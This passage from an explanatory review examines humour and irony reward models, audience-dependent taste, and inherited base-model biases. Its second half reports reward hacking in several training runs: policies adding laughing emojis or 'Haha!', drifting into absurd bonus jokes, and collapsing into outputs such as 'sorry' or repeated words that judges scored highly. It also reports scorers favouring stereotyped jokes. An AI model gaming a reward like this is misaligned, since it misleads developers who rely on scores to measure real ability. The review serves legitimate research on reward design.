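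One remedy in the same paper is to predict a distribution of scores for each text. The traveller's remark would then have a wider spread than a dull remark. Predicting disagreement about humour is difficult, however. *SemEval 2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that used 10,000 short texts, each rated by 20 people aged 18 to 70. The competing systems were good at detecting humour but were worse at predicting which texts would divide the raters.

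### Voters with opposite tastes

Real voters seem to form groups a little like those in the queue. In *Who Laughs with Whom?*, Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues (2026) studied Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give witty answers to a prompt. They collected 57,751 votes by 276 regular users of an Oogiri website and sorted the users into seven clusters by the answers they had voted for. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each cluster, with scores for features of the answers, such as length, slang or jokes at the writer's own expense.

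Self-referential humour scored +0.61 in one cluster and −0.61 in another. The users who most disliked it also disliked surreal nonsense, which was the favourite feature of a third cluster. Most clusters shared some tastes, including wordplay and moderate length.

The clusters overlap heavily, with a separation score of 0.025 on a scale where 1 means completely distinct groups. Murakami and colleagues also estimated the preferences from the same votes that defined the clusters, which probably exaggerates the differences. But an earlier study, *Humor in Word Embeddings* (2019), grouped people by which single words they found funny, and some of its groups differed significantly in age or gender, though the grouping used neither.

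Murakami and colleagues also had three language models choose the funniest answer to each prompt. GPT-5.1's feature scores correlated at 0.57 with those of one cluster of users, who liked dialogue and longer answers, but at −0.22 with those of all users together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, at 0.52 and −0.26. These two models' choices partly match those of a particular group, but comparing them only with the average voter would suggest that they cannot judge Oogiri at all.

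### A joke-writing system and three audiences

The best evidence on whether a reward carries over from one audience to another comes from an entry in a joke-writing competition. In *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026), systems wrote short jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese. Each joke had to relate to a news headline or meet a condition such as including an unusual pair of words, so that systems couldn't repeat memorised jokes. People compared the jokes in pairs, and the organisers converted their votes into ratings.

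Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, argue that current models can write plenty of plausible jokes and that the hard part is picking the funniest. Their system had Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 generate 50 candidates for each task by listing associations and then combining them into jokes. A preference model then chose among the candidates. This is a weaker use of a preference score than training a policy on it, because the models generating the jokes never adapt to the preference model.

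The preference data came from Humor Arena, a website where visitors compare one-liners written by different language models. Tikhonov and Ivanov released 2,543 comparisons from 391 sessions. Visitors could pick either joke, or mark both as good or both as bad. The preference model was trained only on comparisons with a winner, so its training data didn't show whether a winning joke was good.

To make the model interpretable, the researchers had a language model write seven to ten short notes on how the two jokes in each training pair differed. They grouped several thousand notes by similarity and merged duplicates, which left 17 features, including Clear Punchline, Economy of Words, Self-Deprecation and Dark Humor. For a new pair, a language model rates which joke fits each feature better, from 0 for the second joke to 1 for the first. In one pair, the first joke is an exchange about knowing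 every digit of pi, just not the order, and the second is a pun on an irrational fear of pi. This pair scores 1.0 for natural dialogue and 0.0 for purposeful wordplay. A regression then fits a weight for each feature to people's choices between jokes, which makes the result close to a rubric with learned weights.

Tikhonov and Ivanov also trained the same kind of model on votes on Reddit jokes and, separately, on judgments by paid assessors from the company Scale AI. They then tested each model on all three audiences' preferences, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

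| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The Reddit model was the most accurate on its own audience but almost useless on the others. A developer who had tested it only on Reddit would have chosen the worst of the three for general use. The other two models did much better on Reddit than the Reddit model did on their audiences. The Scale AI model was even more accurate on Reddit than on new judgments by its own assessors, perhaps because Reddit votes produce pairs with a more obvious winner.

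The jokes changed along with the judges, so these differences don't purely reflect taste. Humor Arena contains only AI-generated one-liners, while the Scale AI assessors judged a mixture of human and AI jokes. The Reddit model may have failed because its audience was unusual or because it was trained on a different sort of joke. Both are problems for a reward, since a policy's jokes won't look much like Reddit's either.

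Clear Punchline and Subverting Expectations were useful on every dataset, while other features mattered only to particular communities. These two features come close to describing what makes something a joke at all, and the second almost restates incongruity theory. They may not help much with irony. The traveller's deadpan remark has no obvious punchline, and it would score higher than "great, great, great" on another of the 17 features, Subtlety Over Obviousness. Two audiences could agree on which features each remark has and still rank the remarks in opposite orders, because they weight Clear Punchline and Subtlety Over Obviousness differently.

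When asked which joke was better, without the features, a language model chose correctly only 41% of the time on Reddit, 32% on Scale AI and 37% on Humor Arena, all below the 50% expected from guessing. Either the judge systematically favoured the jokes people disliked, or the scoring counted unclear answers as mistakes. Tikhonov and Ivanov don't explain the result, so their model's large advantage over this judge is hard to interpret.

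Their system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. This is weaker support for the preference model than it sounds, because the organisers give systems the same rank when they can't separate them by votes. In *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking* (2026), the organiser Santiago Castro told another team that it had come first "along with 8 other systems (including the baseline)". The baseline was Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, and Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues report that it tied for first in every part of the competition.

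The competition therefore doesn't show that choosing jokes with a preference model helped. The voters may have been the wrong audience for this model. They were a mixture of internet volunteers and paid annotators, according to the MWAHAHA Competition's *Results*. Tikhonov and Ivanov had hoped to use trial results to adjust their model to these voters, but the schedule didn't allow it, so they relied on Humor Arena. They also used the same 17 features in all three languages.

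### What an upvote counts

Reddit votes are attractive as training data because there are so many of them, but a joke can't get votes from people who never see it. Roughly,

$$\ln(\text{upvotes}) = \ln(\text{readers}) + \ln(\text{share of readers who upvote}).$$

Suppose 1,000 people read one joke and 10% upvote it, while 20,000 people read another and 2% upvote it. The second gets 400 upvotes to the first's 100, although readers were five times as likely to upvote the first. A joke posted when few people are online may drop out of view before most of the forum sees it. Early votes also make a post more visible, which brings in more votes. *Oogiri-Master* (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticises earlier humour datasets for letting raters see how popular an answer already was.

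Luck unrelated to a joke's text only makes the scores noisier, but a pattern that can be predicted from the text is worse because it becomes part of the reward. If jokes on a certain topic tend to reach the front page, a policy can raise its reward by switching to that topic.

Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, trained a scorer on jokes from Reddit's r/Jokes forum to predict the logarithm of one plus the number of upvotes. On jokes outside its training data, its predictions correlated with the real values at about 0.5, so they accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation. The researchers used the scorer to study whether offensive jokes get higher humour scores.

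The study used 10,000 set-ups from r/Jokes. A classifier had marked the original jokes as containing stereotypes, but not the set-ups alone. Six open models each wrote five punchlines per set-up, and the scorer picked the funniest of the five. A language model then rated the jokes for stereotypes and toxicity. Average humour scores were up to 7% higher for jokes with stronger stereotypes and about 6% higher for more toxic ones.

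A general language model that scored the jokes for humour showed the same tendency, so Reddit's voters can't be the whole explanation. It rated 81% of strongly stereotypical jokes hilarious, compared with 69% of those without stereotypes. The correlations were weak, at about 0.10 for stereotypes and 0.21 for toxicity. The choice of set-ups may also have contributed. They came from jokes whose original punchlines relied on a stereotype, so a punchline that used one may have fitted better.

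Dogra and colleagues checked the pattern against human ratings of AI-written satirical headlines. Of the 39 GPT-4 headlines that people found funny, 8 (20.5%) contained stereotypes, compared with 5 of the other 55 (9.1%). These samples are small, so the evidence is weak. The toxicity results are even harder to trust, because the evaluator also marked about 82% of the original, serious headlines as toxic. It may have classified grim news as toxic.

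The paper describes a loop in which models produce harmful jokes and scorers reward them. The experiment showed only half of that loop, because it selected the best of five punchlines but didn't train any model on the scores. Training would optimise for the scores much more strongly than choosing among five punchlines does, so even a small bonus for stereotypes could matter.

### Language models as an audience

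A developer could use a general language model as the judge instead of voters, but that also means choosing an audience. In the Cards Against Humanity experiment, the five models agreed with one another more often than with the players. Fettach and colleagues also looked at what kinds of cards the models chose.

Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek chose cards with bodily humour 31% to 40% of the time, compared with 21% for people, and all four chose sexual themes more often than people did. All five models, including GPT-5.2, largely avoided politics and identity. Cards about politics and society made up 14% of people's choices but 6% to 8% of the models'. Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training may discourage the transgressive humour the game rewards, but if so, it has apparently discouraged some kinds much more than others.

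Each model's choices depended partly on factors unrelated to the joke. DeepSeek favoured the third card in the list and Grok the last. Fettach and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used only the topics and positions of the ten cards, without the prompt the cards were meant to complete. It predicted 34% to 36% of the choices by Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, compared with 10% for guessing. A reward from such a judge could train a policy to write about certain topics whether or not they suited the prompt. Shuffling the cards and averaging the choices would reduce the position bias but not the preference for certain topics.

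The low agreement with people might have hidden a close match with one demographic group. Fettach and colleagues looked for this among 824 players and found no sign of large differences, though they had too few players to detect small ones. Groups based on sense of humour might still show a difference, as the Oogiri clusters did.

Model judges also vary in how much humour they accept. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) tested jokes that target nobody and involve no social identity. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini scored about 4.8 for accepting this friendly humour, near the maximum, while Claude scored 3.0. Claude was also the only model to treat self-deprecating jokes with caution. Models may also judge humour by different criteria from people. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, by Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2026), models' ratings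 of Oogiri answers depended most on novelty, while people's depended most on empathy.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model trained on human votes keeps some of the preferences of the language model it was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary as a possible answer. This finds the highest-scoring answer with certainty, without sampling.

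They then compared how the models ranked two groups of words from a list validated by psychologists. Words for *agency* concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and words for *communion* concern relationships, such as "love" and "family". Over 54 versions of the question, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. One developer had trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preferences, yet the Gemma model's top answers were variants of "Love" and the Llama model's were variants of "Freedom".

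The difference was moderate. Even the Llama models averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. But the same difference appeared in the word probabilities of Llama and Gemma before any instruction tuning or preference training, which suggests it came from pretraining.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical settings and the same 77,000 preference comparisons. The gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, the two became close only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

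None of this involved humour, and one-word answers are very different from jokes. Still, Humor Arena has about 2,500 comparisons, and Zhou and colleagues' successful fine-tuning on *New Yorker* voters used 5,580. Those 5,580 clearly taught GPT-4o something about the voters' taste, but were probably too few to remove the preferences it already had, especially for jokes unlike the captions. In the airport queue, where the votes split evenly, a small preference left over from the base model could decide which remark scores higher.

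### Rewards for a stated audience

None of this seems to be a defect as long as the developer names the audience. Comedians write for a particular audience, and nobody thinks a joke has failed just because a different audience wouldn't laugh. Similarly, a reward model meant to predict what *New Yorker* voters enjoy can work as intended even if Reddit's voters would hate the results. Naming the audience also turns a vague goal, "funny", into one that people can test.

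Such a reward has to take the audience as an input. With $g$ for the audience, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B \mid g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A,\,g) - r(B,\,g))}}.$$

In the queue example, the gap between the traveller's remark and "great, great, great" is then 2.2 for the first group and −2.2 for the second, so the two remarks no longer wrongly appear equally good.

A reward model can learn that the people who love one remark dislike another only if its data record which votes came from the same person. Predicting a distribution of scores for each text isn't enough, as *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out, because it loses the identity of the annotators from one comparison to the next. If both remarks got half high scores and half low ones, their distributions would be identical, and neither would show that the people who scored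 one high had scored the other low.

Voters should see jokes in random order with the vote counts hidden, and they should judge jokes like the ones the policy will write, not just jokes from an old forum. A developer could also train two reward models from different base models on the same votes. If the two give a joke different scores, the votes weren't enough to determine its score, and at least one of the scores reflects its base model more than the audience.

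Describing an audience in a prompt would be far cheaper than collecting its votes, but at present it is a poor substitute. In the Oogiri study, asking Gemini 3 Pro to judge as a 45-year-old woman raised its correlation with one cluster from 0.39 to 0.63. Nobody knows the ages or genders of that cluster's members, so the persona may have matched their taste by accident. Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the voters' choices helped with *New Yorker* captions, but personas barely did.

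A developer who names an audience must also decide how narrow it should be. *New Yorker* readers disagree among themselves, so their average can hide the same kind of split as the queue's. Dividing them into smaller groups makes each average more meaningful but leaves fewer votes to learn it from, so the base model's preferences can have more influence.

The people a joke is about may not be in its audience. Even a reward model that predicted r/Jokes votes perfectly would give high scores to jokes that rely on stereotypes if the forum's voters enjoyed them. A developer who objects to that needs a separate limit on harmful jokes, because a more accurate model of the voters would just match their taste more closely.

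## What happens when a model is trained to please a humour reward?

There is little evidence so far that training on a humour reward makes a model funnier. Some models barely changed, while others scored higher by adding laughing emojis, piling up absurdities or repeating one word. Most of this evidence concerns jokes and banter, but the earliest experiment covered here used a reward for irony.

Training is a harder test of a reward model than labelling because the policy determines which texts the reward model scores. Suppose a reward model gives very high scores to a kind of nonsense that makes up one in 5,000 of the policy's outputs. A fixed test of 500 outputs has about a 90% chance of containing none of it, so the test will probably miss the flaw. A policy that writes 100,000 texts during training would produce the nonsense about 20 times at its initial rate, and the actual number will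 be higher because each high reward makes the nonsense more likely.

Several of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several outputs for the same request, and training compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

Training makes outputs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. It can therefore reinforce a shortcut only after the policy has produced an output that uses it.

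### An irony detector as the reward

Zhu, Yu and Wan (2019), in *A Neural Approach to Irony Generation*, trained a small network to turn sincere tweets into ironic ones. Given "I hate to be ignored", it was supposed to write "I love to be ignored". Its main reward came from an irony classifier:

$$R = p(\text{ironic} \mid \text{output}) - p(\text{ironic} \mid \text{input}).$$

A second reward measured whether the speaker's real feeling stayed the same, and a separate exercise trained the network to preserve the tweet's content.

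The network rewrote a complaint about failing to extract data with Python as "not able to accountable accountable from accountable using accountable accountable". Zhu and colleagues explain that the reward encourages any word that the classifier scores highly. They reduced the repetition by making the trained network less likely to reuse a word when generating text. Applying the same restriction during training made the results worse. They also tried a fluency reward from a language model trained on tweets, but it was too inaccurate to help.

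The reward classifier had learned from poor labels. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on a small existing dataset, used it to label about 660,000 tweets, and then trained the reward classifier on those labels. One tweet labelled sincere was "friday night and here i am playing fifa . wonderful", which already looks ironic. The policy changed "friday" to "feel" and "fifa" to "just", but kept "wonderful".

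Four annotators ranked the outputs of six systems on 50 tweets. The new system came first for irony, with an average rank of 2.40. The runner-up, at 2.91, mostly returned the tweet unchanged, so the new system had only a small lead over doing nothing. These networks were trained only on tweets, and a reward built on a modern pretrained model might do much better.

*ViSP* (2025) describes a newer system that writes sarcastic text to accompany images, again with a sarcasm evaluator as the reward. Its training includes a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting away from a reference model (the *KL penalty*). The reference is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. In *ViSP* it is a moving average that slowly follows the policy, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it can eventually move.

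### Predicted laughter as the reward

The most careful study of shortcuts in a humour reward, *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026), concerns ordinary conversation. Larson wanted a model that could respond to teasing or turn frustration into a joke while getting on with a task. Two language models, the policy being trained and a partner, talk while doing something dull together, such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. On about half the turns, the partner teases the policy, jokes, complains, swears or points out something odd. The policy's instructions are to reply naturally in one or two sentences, and they don't mention humour.

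A third model acts as the audience. After each of the policy's replies, it continues the conversation as the other participant, and the reward depends on the probability that this continuation begins with laughter. This model is an unusual prompted judge because it is not asked whether anything is funny.

Larson evaluated each conversation with a composite score:

$$C = B\,F\,(1 - S)\left(1 + \tfrac{T}{2}\right).$$

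$F$ is the share of replies that stay on topic, and $S$ measures how much the policy repeats itself. The format part, $B$, is 1 if no reply contains Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters or text between asterisks, and 0 otherwise. The humour part, $T$, is the average score of all the policy's replies. Each reply scores $1 + L/18.4$, or 0 if that is negative, where $L$ is the natural logarithm of the probability of laughter after the reply. A reply scores 1 if laughter is certain and 0 if the probability is about one in 100 million or lower.

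The policy could score 1 without any predicted laughter, as long as it stayed on topic, never repeated itself and passed the format checks. A perfect humour score would raise that to 1.5. Training used a weighted sum of similar components, which let Larson change how much humour counted.

### Three shortcuts and their fixes

Larson first added "Haha!" to the end of the policy's replies in 500 stored conversations. This raised the log-probability of laughter by 6.36 nats on average. Each nat multiplies the probability by $e$, or about 2.72, so this increase makes laughter about 580 times as likely. A laughing emoji added 5.75 nats.

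The laughter usually still remained unlikely. In the first training run, its average log-probability was about −14.3, or one chance in 1.6 million, and adding 6.36 nats raises that to about one in 2,800. Because the reward is logarithmic, this increases it as much as going from one in 580 to certainty would. A reward based on the probability itself would barely have risen with that first increase, but it would also have given the policy very little to learn from at the start.

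On the scale of $T$, "Haha!" is worth about 0.35 for a single reply. Suppose a policy writes four remarks about the cancelled flight, with these invented humour scores:

| Remark | Humour score | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| "This is so annoying. Haha!" | 0.55 | +1.67 |
| "Wonderful. I was hoping to spend the night at the airport." | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| "Oh great, great, great, a cancelled flight." | 0.25 | −0.56 |
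| "This is so annoying." | 0.20 | −0.93 |

The reward model ranks the three original remarks correctly, but training would still make the traveller's remark less likely, because "Haha!" raises the group's average score above that remark's score.

Larson's fix was to delete laughter from the copy of the policy's replies given to the audience model. In a test of 14 endings that suggest laughter, "Haha!", "lol", "lmfao" and several others had each added between 5.3 and 7.5 nats before the fix and added almost nothing after it. But three emojis and the emoticon "xD" weren't on the deletion list and still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats, and "(laughs)" fell from 7 nats to about 2. Even "Nice!" added 1.19 nats before the fix, though "Okay." added nothing.

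The second shortcut was the partner's laughter. If the partner had laughed earlier in the conversation, the audience model was more likely to predict laughter again, whatever the policy had just written. Larson scored the same conversations with and without the partner's laughter and found that it raised $T$ by 0.102, or nearly 2 nats, on turns that followed a partner's laugh. Across 12,800 training conversations, the partner's laughter predicted differences in the humour score better than any other feature Larson measured.

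The fix was to delete laughter from both speakers' text. This stops the policy from being rewarded for having a cheerful partner, but it may also remove useful evidence, because some of the partner's laughs were presumably responses to the policy's jokes. Larson also points out that laughter in a message may add to people's amusement, which the experiments didn't test.

The third shortcut affected a reward that Larson rejected before training. The reward was meant to capture the idea that a good joke is surprising but makes sense. A model predicted an ordinary reply and then a reply with a twist. The policy's reply passed if it was far from the ordinary reply but closer to the one with a twist. The distances came from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

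Larson tried the test on 50 witty replies and on 50 real replies with their words in random order. It passed 12 of the witty replies and 13 of the shuffled ones. Shuffling makes a text unlike any ordinary reply while keeping all its words, and the embeddings evidently didn't capture the loss of meaning. The test also rejected 38 of the witty replies, so it would have been a poor reward even if it had rejected every shuffled one.

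The attempted fix was a fluency check based on the probability a chat model assigned to the text. It perfectly separated real from shuffled text on the same replies. But the surprise test and fluency check together also rejected some witty replies and failed Larson's other validation checks. Fluency checks have difficulty with humour because a good punchline is often improbable.

Larson devised all three shortcuts as tests. The trained policy didn't discover them, and it rarely used even the four emojis and emoticons that the deletion list had missed. Across about 150,000 replies, these appeared at most 15 times per 16,000 replies. The policy may have written them too rarely for training to reinforce them. If so, a longer run or a more casual starting model could have produced a different result.

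### Three training runs

Larson trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in three runs of 200 steps, each continuing from the one before. Humour made up 30% of the training reward in the first run and 60% in the other two. Only the third run deleted both speakers' laughter, and it also adjusted more weights than the earlier runs. Larson set the targets before each run and compared the trained model with the original on conversations with the same task and schedule of provocations.

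| Run | Change in composite score | Target | Change in humour part | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.0593 | 0.03 | almost none | none |
| Second | +0.0257 | 0.03 | +0.0032 | 0.015 |
| Third | +0.0903 | 0.02 | +0.0092 | 0.015 |
| Third, first repeat test | +0.0951 | – | +0.0148 | 0.015 |
| Third, second repeat test | +0.1092 | – | +0.0086 | 0.015 |

The composite improved reliably, by 0.0903, but humour contributed little. If every conversation gained equally, the 0.0092 rise in $T$ added at most about 0.0046, a twentieth of the improvement. Most of the gain came from a drop in the number of conversations that scored zero, from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. Conversations that scored above zero averaged about 0.8, so having 74 fewer zeros accounts for roughly 0.06, or two-thirds of the improvement.

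A conversation scores zero if even one reply contains a Chinese character or an asterisked phrase. In the first repeat test, the share of replies that failed these checks fell from 2.56% to 1.39%. The policy seems to have learned mainly to avoid formatting mistakes. That is a reasonable response to this reward, but a developer who saw only the composite score could have mistaken it for a better sense of humour.

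The humour part rose slightly, by 0.0092. This corresponds to about 0.17 nats and makes laughter roughly 18% more likely, but reaching the target required about 32%. The second run's smaller gain fell from 0.0032 to 0.0001 when Larson rescored its conversations with a different scorer and both speakers' laughter deleted.

The audience model's scores were also noisy. When Larson sent it 200 requests at once, repeated scores for the same text typically differed by 1.4 to 1.7 nats, or 0.08 to 0.09 on the scale of $T$. Averaging over 1,000 conversations removes most of that noise, but a training group had only eight. The real training system sent 24 requests at a time, and Larson didn't measure the noise under that load.

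No human raters compared the trained policy with the original, so nobody knows whether people would have found it funnier. Larson doesn't conclude that training can't teach conversational humour, and these runs couldn't show that because they tested only one model family, one training method and one audience model. The audience model's rankings of conversational replies were negatively correlated with those of a scorer that Larson trained on *New Yorker* caption ratings. Larson's own preferences favoured the audience model, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one person, who also designed the experiment.

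### When the policy finds the shortcut

In another experiment, the policy learned the laughter shortcut on its own. A developer trained Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, to be funny, and wrote an informal account of the work. The developer first fine-tuned the model on 48,000 examples of online humour, including tweets, TikTok transcripts and pieces from university humour magazines, then used reinforcement learning with a seven-item rubric. The items included whether a response used specific names and whether it committed to a single premise and heightened it. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, scored each item.

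After a few hundred steps, the policy was ending every sentence with laughing emojis, which was associated with higher scores from the judge. Neither of the two rubric items that the developer quotes concerns emojis, so the judge's general impression apparently still affected its marks even though "funny" had been split into concrete questions. Kimi K2 may have found this shortcut when Larson's policy didn't because it had already learned to use such emojis from social media, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

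The developer responded by adding an eighth rule that automatically gave a zero for laugh signals, hedging, comments about the joke itself and phrases typical of AI writing. The developer was happy with the final model and published samples from it, but reported no comparison by other people.

Two other sources of training data failed before they could be used to train a reward. The developer had hoped to rank TikTok comments by their likes, but the top ones were things like a row of laughing emojis with 50,000 likes, which reacted to a joke but contained none for a model to learn from. The developer also had GPT-4o-mini write "funny" and "unfunny" versions of the same material. The funny versions were long, manic and full of references, while the unfunny ones were often closer to real deadpan. Training on those pairs would have made a model worse at judging irony, because it would have taught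 the model to prefer "great, great, great" to the traveller's remark.

*Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a 2025 blog post, describes a policy that exploited a judge's taste. The policy was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and GPT-4.1 scored its jokes. When the blogger asked GPT-4.1 only how funny each joke was, the policy repeated classic jokes. Under a more detailed rubric that also rewarded originality, it switched to absurd humour, often with a "bonus joke" at the end. One response, with a bonus joke about a tiny alien spaceship, scored 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality.

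The blogger disagreed with that score and changed the prompt again, asking for a single humour rating that took originality into account. The reward climbed smoothly. The policy began to write about people scammed by the devil, including one with a timeshare in hell, so the blogger restarted from an earlier point in training. The eventual winner was absurd in a solemn, pseudo-profound way, and the blogger called it garbage.

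Readers of the post tried other judges. One asked Claude 3.7 to rate a joke and got 6 out of 10. When the reader told Claude to expect many jokes, some of them bad, and to be completely honest, it lowered the rating to 3 and criticised the joke accurately. Another reader tried something similar and still got a 7. Someone suggested averaging three judges, but that wouldn't remove tastes the models share, and they did share tastes in Cards Against Humanity.

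All of this rests on one blogger's taste, but it does show that a rising reward curve reveals little, since the blogger's curves looked good throughout.

### A judge with human votes behind it

*Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026) tested a judge trained on human votes from the *New Yorker* caption contest. The judge was a scalar reward model built on a pretrained image-and-language model and trained on pairs of captions with the Bradley-Terry loss. It picked the crowd's favourite in 64.7% of pairs from new cartoons. The policy, Qwen3-4B, first learned from good human captions and then trained against the judge with GRPO.

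Some versions added a second reward, called CoVO, which is meant to measure surprise and relevance. It gives a higher score to a caption that is improbable given the cartoon's description, provided that a language model could still predict the description from the caption. This resembles Larson's surprise test but uses probabilities instead of embeddings.

With small training steps, training had almost no effect, and more than 70% of the captions stayed word for word the same. To check that the training code worked, Lange replaced the humour reward with a trivial one that rewarded captions above a minimum length. That reward rose by 26% in 500 steps, so the policy could learn when the reward was easy to follow.

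Larger step sizes raised the humour score, from 0.846 to 1.093 in one version that used only the judge, but the policy then gave the same caption for all 44 test cartoons. Depending on the reward and the step size, this caption was "Looks more like an miracle than an miracle", the word "myth" repeated, blank space, or "sorry". The judge scored these strings above the policy's earlier 44 different captions. Policies trained on CoVO collapsed at step sizes ten times smaller than policies trained on the judge alone did.

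Lange tried to repair the judge by adding empty captions, repeated words and strings of punctuation to its training data, all with a humour score of zero. The judge learned to recognise these artificial examples almost perfectly, but it still scored "sorry" above natural captions. Its accuracy on human-written captions also fell from 81% to 62% on the measure Lange used for this test. Lange had required in advance that the new judge rank real captions above degenerate ones at least 80% of the time. It fell short, so Lange did not train a policy on it.

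Lange describes the "sorry" output as the word "repeated 44 times". There were 44 test cartoons, so the model may have written "sorry" once as the caption for each. If so, that would help explain why the repair failed, since a single ordinary word doesn't look much like a loop or a row of punctuation marks.

Even before any collapse, the judge and human readers disagreed. The judge preferred the policies' captions to human-written ones in about 60% of comparisons. Lange then asked 46 people to rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons, and they ranked the human caption above the one from the GRPO-trained policy 78.9% of the time. The two results aren't quite comparable, because the human captions in the survey came from the top tenth of the contest, while the judge's comparisons used a broader sample. Still, the judge's preferences didn't show how far the policy was from the best human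 writing.

In a survey, people chose captions from before the GRPO training over captions from after it 51.8% of the time, which could easily be chance. The survey can't show whether the judge scored humour well, because the version of the model it tested had been trained with small steps and had barely changed.

Lange also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO) in repeated rounds, with the judge and CoVO choosing the preferred captions. In some runs, the policy drifted into long-winded English or fragments of several languages. The bad text appeared when the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choices are, was 0.7 or 1.0. At 0.8, the setting for the main evaluation, the output looked coherent. A developer who inspects outputs at only one temperature could therefore miss this damage.

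### Training directly on preferences

*Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of caption writing that Larson summarises, found mixed results with preference training. Its RLHF-trained model had a lower overall win rate than *best-of-N* selection, which generates several captions and keeps the best one. DPO improved on the untrained model when each system's best captions were compared.

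With best-of-N, as in Tikhonov and Ivanov's joke-writing system, the writing model never adapts to the scorer, so repeated selection won't make "sorry" more common, however good or bad the scorer is. The drawbacks are that every request needs several captions and the model never gets better at writing them.

*HumorGen* tested preference training with a language model's choices instead of human votes. Two large models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, in the style of characters such as a cynic, an absurdist and an optimist. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the jokes by comparing them in pairs. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter model then learned to imitate the top ten jokes for each prompt. One version of this model then trained with DPO on 6,000 pairs of high-ranked and low-ranked jokes. Another used an offline variant of GRPO, which gives more weight to the better jokes in the fixed set.

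Preference training did not measurably improve the imitation model's ratings. With Llama as the judge, the imitation model was rated 1128 and the DPO version 1124. With Qwen 2.5 as the judge, the DPO version was slightly ahead, at 1138 to 1132. Both differences were within the margin of error. The offline GRPO version did worse, at 1071 with Llama. *HumorGen* attributes this to a few very good jokes raising the average in each group, which left most of the others with negative scores, so training mainly discouraged weak jokes.

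A simpler explanation for DPO's lack of effect may be that the imitation model had already trained on the jokes Llama ranked highest, so the preference pairs contained little it hadn't learned. Neither method trained the policy on rewards for new jokes it wrote, so the experiment can't show how easily a policy would have exploited Llama's preferences.

The evaluation also favours the imitation model. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in Llama's judgment, but Llama had also chosen its training data. The second judge broadly agreed with Llama's rankings, but that agreement is also open to doubt because one of the two models that wrote the training jokes was a Qwen 2.5 model.

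Llama also labelled the winning jokes, marking 85% as absurd, 22.5% as ironic and 12% as deadpan. The losing jokes may have been just as absurd, so these figures don't prove that absurdity helped a joke to win. But they are a reason to check such a judge for a bias against dry humour before using it as a reward for irony.

### Why the shortcuts work

Laughing emojis, "Haha!", bonus jokes and manic exaggeration all accompany amusement in ordinary text. People laugh at their own jokes in messages, and others laugh back. An audience model that predicts more laughter after "Haha!" may therefore be predicting human conversations accurately, but its prediction shouldn't be treated as a measure of how funny the reply was. A more accurate audience model could have the same problem.

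Shuffled words exploit surprise, another quality that accompanies humour. Random word order is surprising but lacks the resolution that makes a joke work. Absurdity is a less extreme version of this. Incongruity is much easier to produce than the other ingredients of humour.

These signs are also much easier to produce than a joke. The traveller's remark works because of the cancelled flight and what passengers want, and she would need a new idea for a lost suitcase. "Haha!" fits after almost anything, and in Larson's test it raised predicted laughter in 88% of the conversations. A policy gets nearly the same feedback each time it adds "Haha!", but the feedback on its jokes varies from one conversation to the next, and it has to learn why. It would therefore probably learn "Haha!" first, even if the reward model scored good jokes just as highly.

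"Sorry" and "accountable" don't fit this pattern, since neither has an obvious connection with amusement. They are more likely accidents of how a scorer treats text unlike its training data. Deleting laughter wouldn't remove them, and a developer couldn't easily guess them in advance.

Irony also has easily copied markers, such as "Oh great", "Yeah, right" and the "/s" tag, which a policy could attach to a plain complaint. But banning them is riskier than banning laughing emojis, because good ironic remarks use some of the same words. A rule against "Wonderful" would give the traveller's remark a score of zero. The Kimi K2 developer's ban on hedging might do the same to the joke "We may be a little late", made by the passenger lying on the terminal floor at two in the morning.

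## Do larger models make more reliable rewards?

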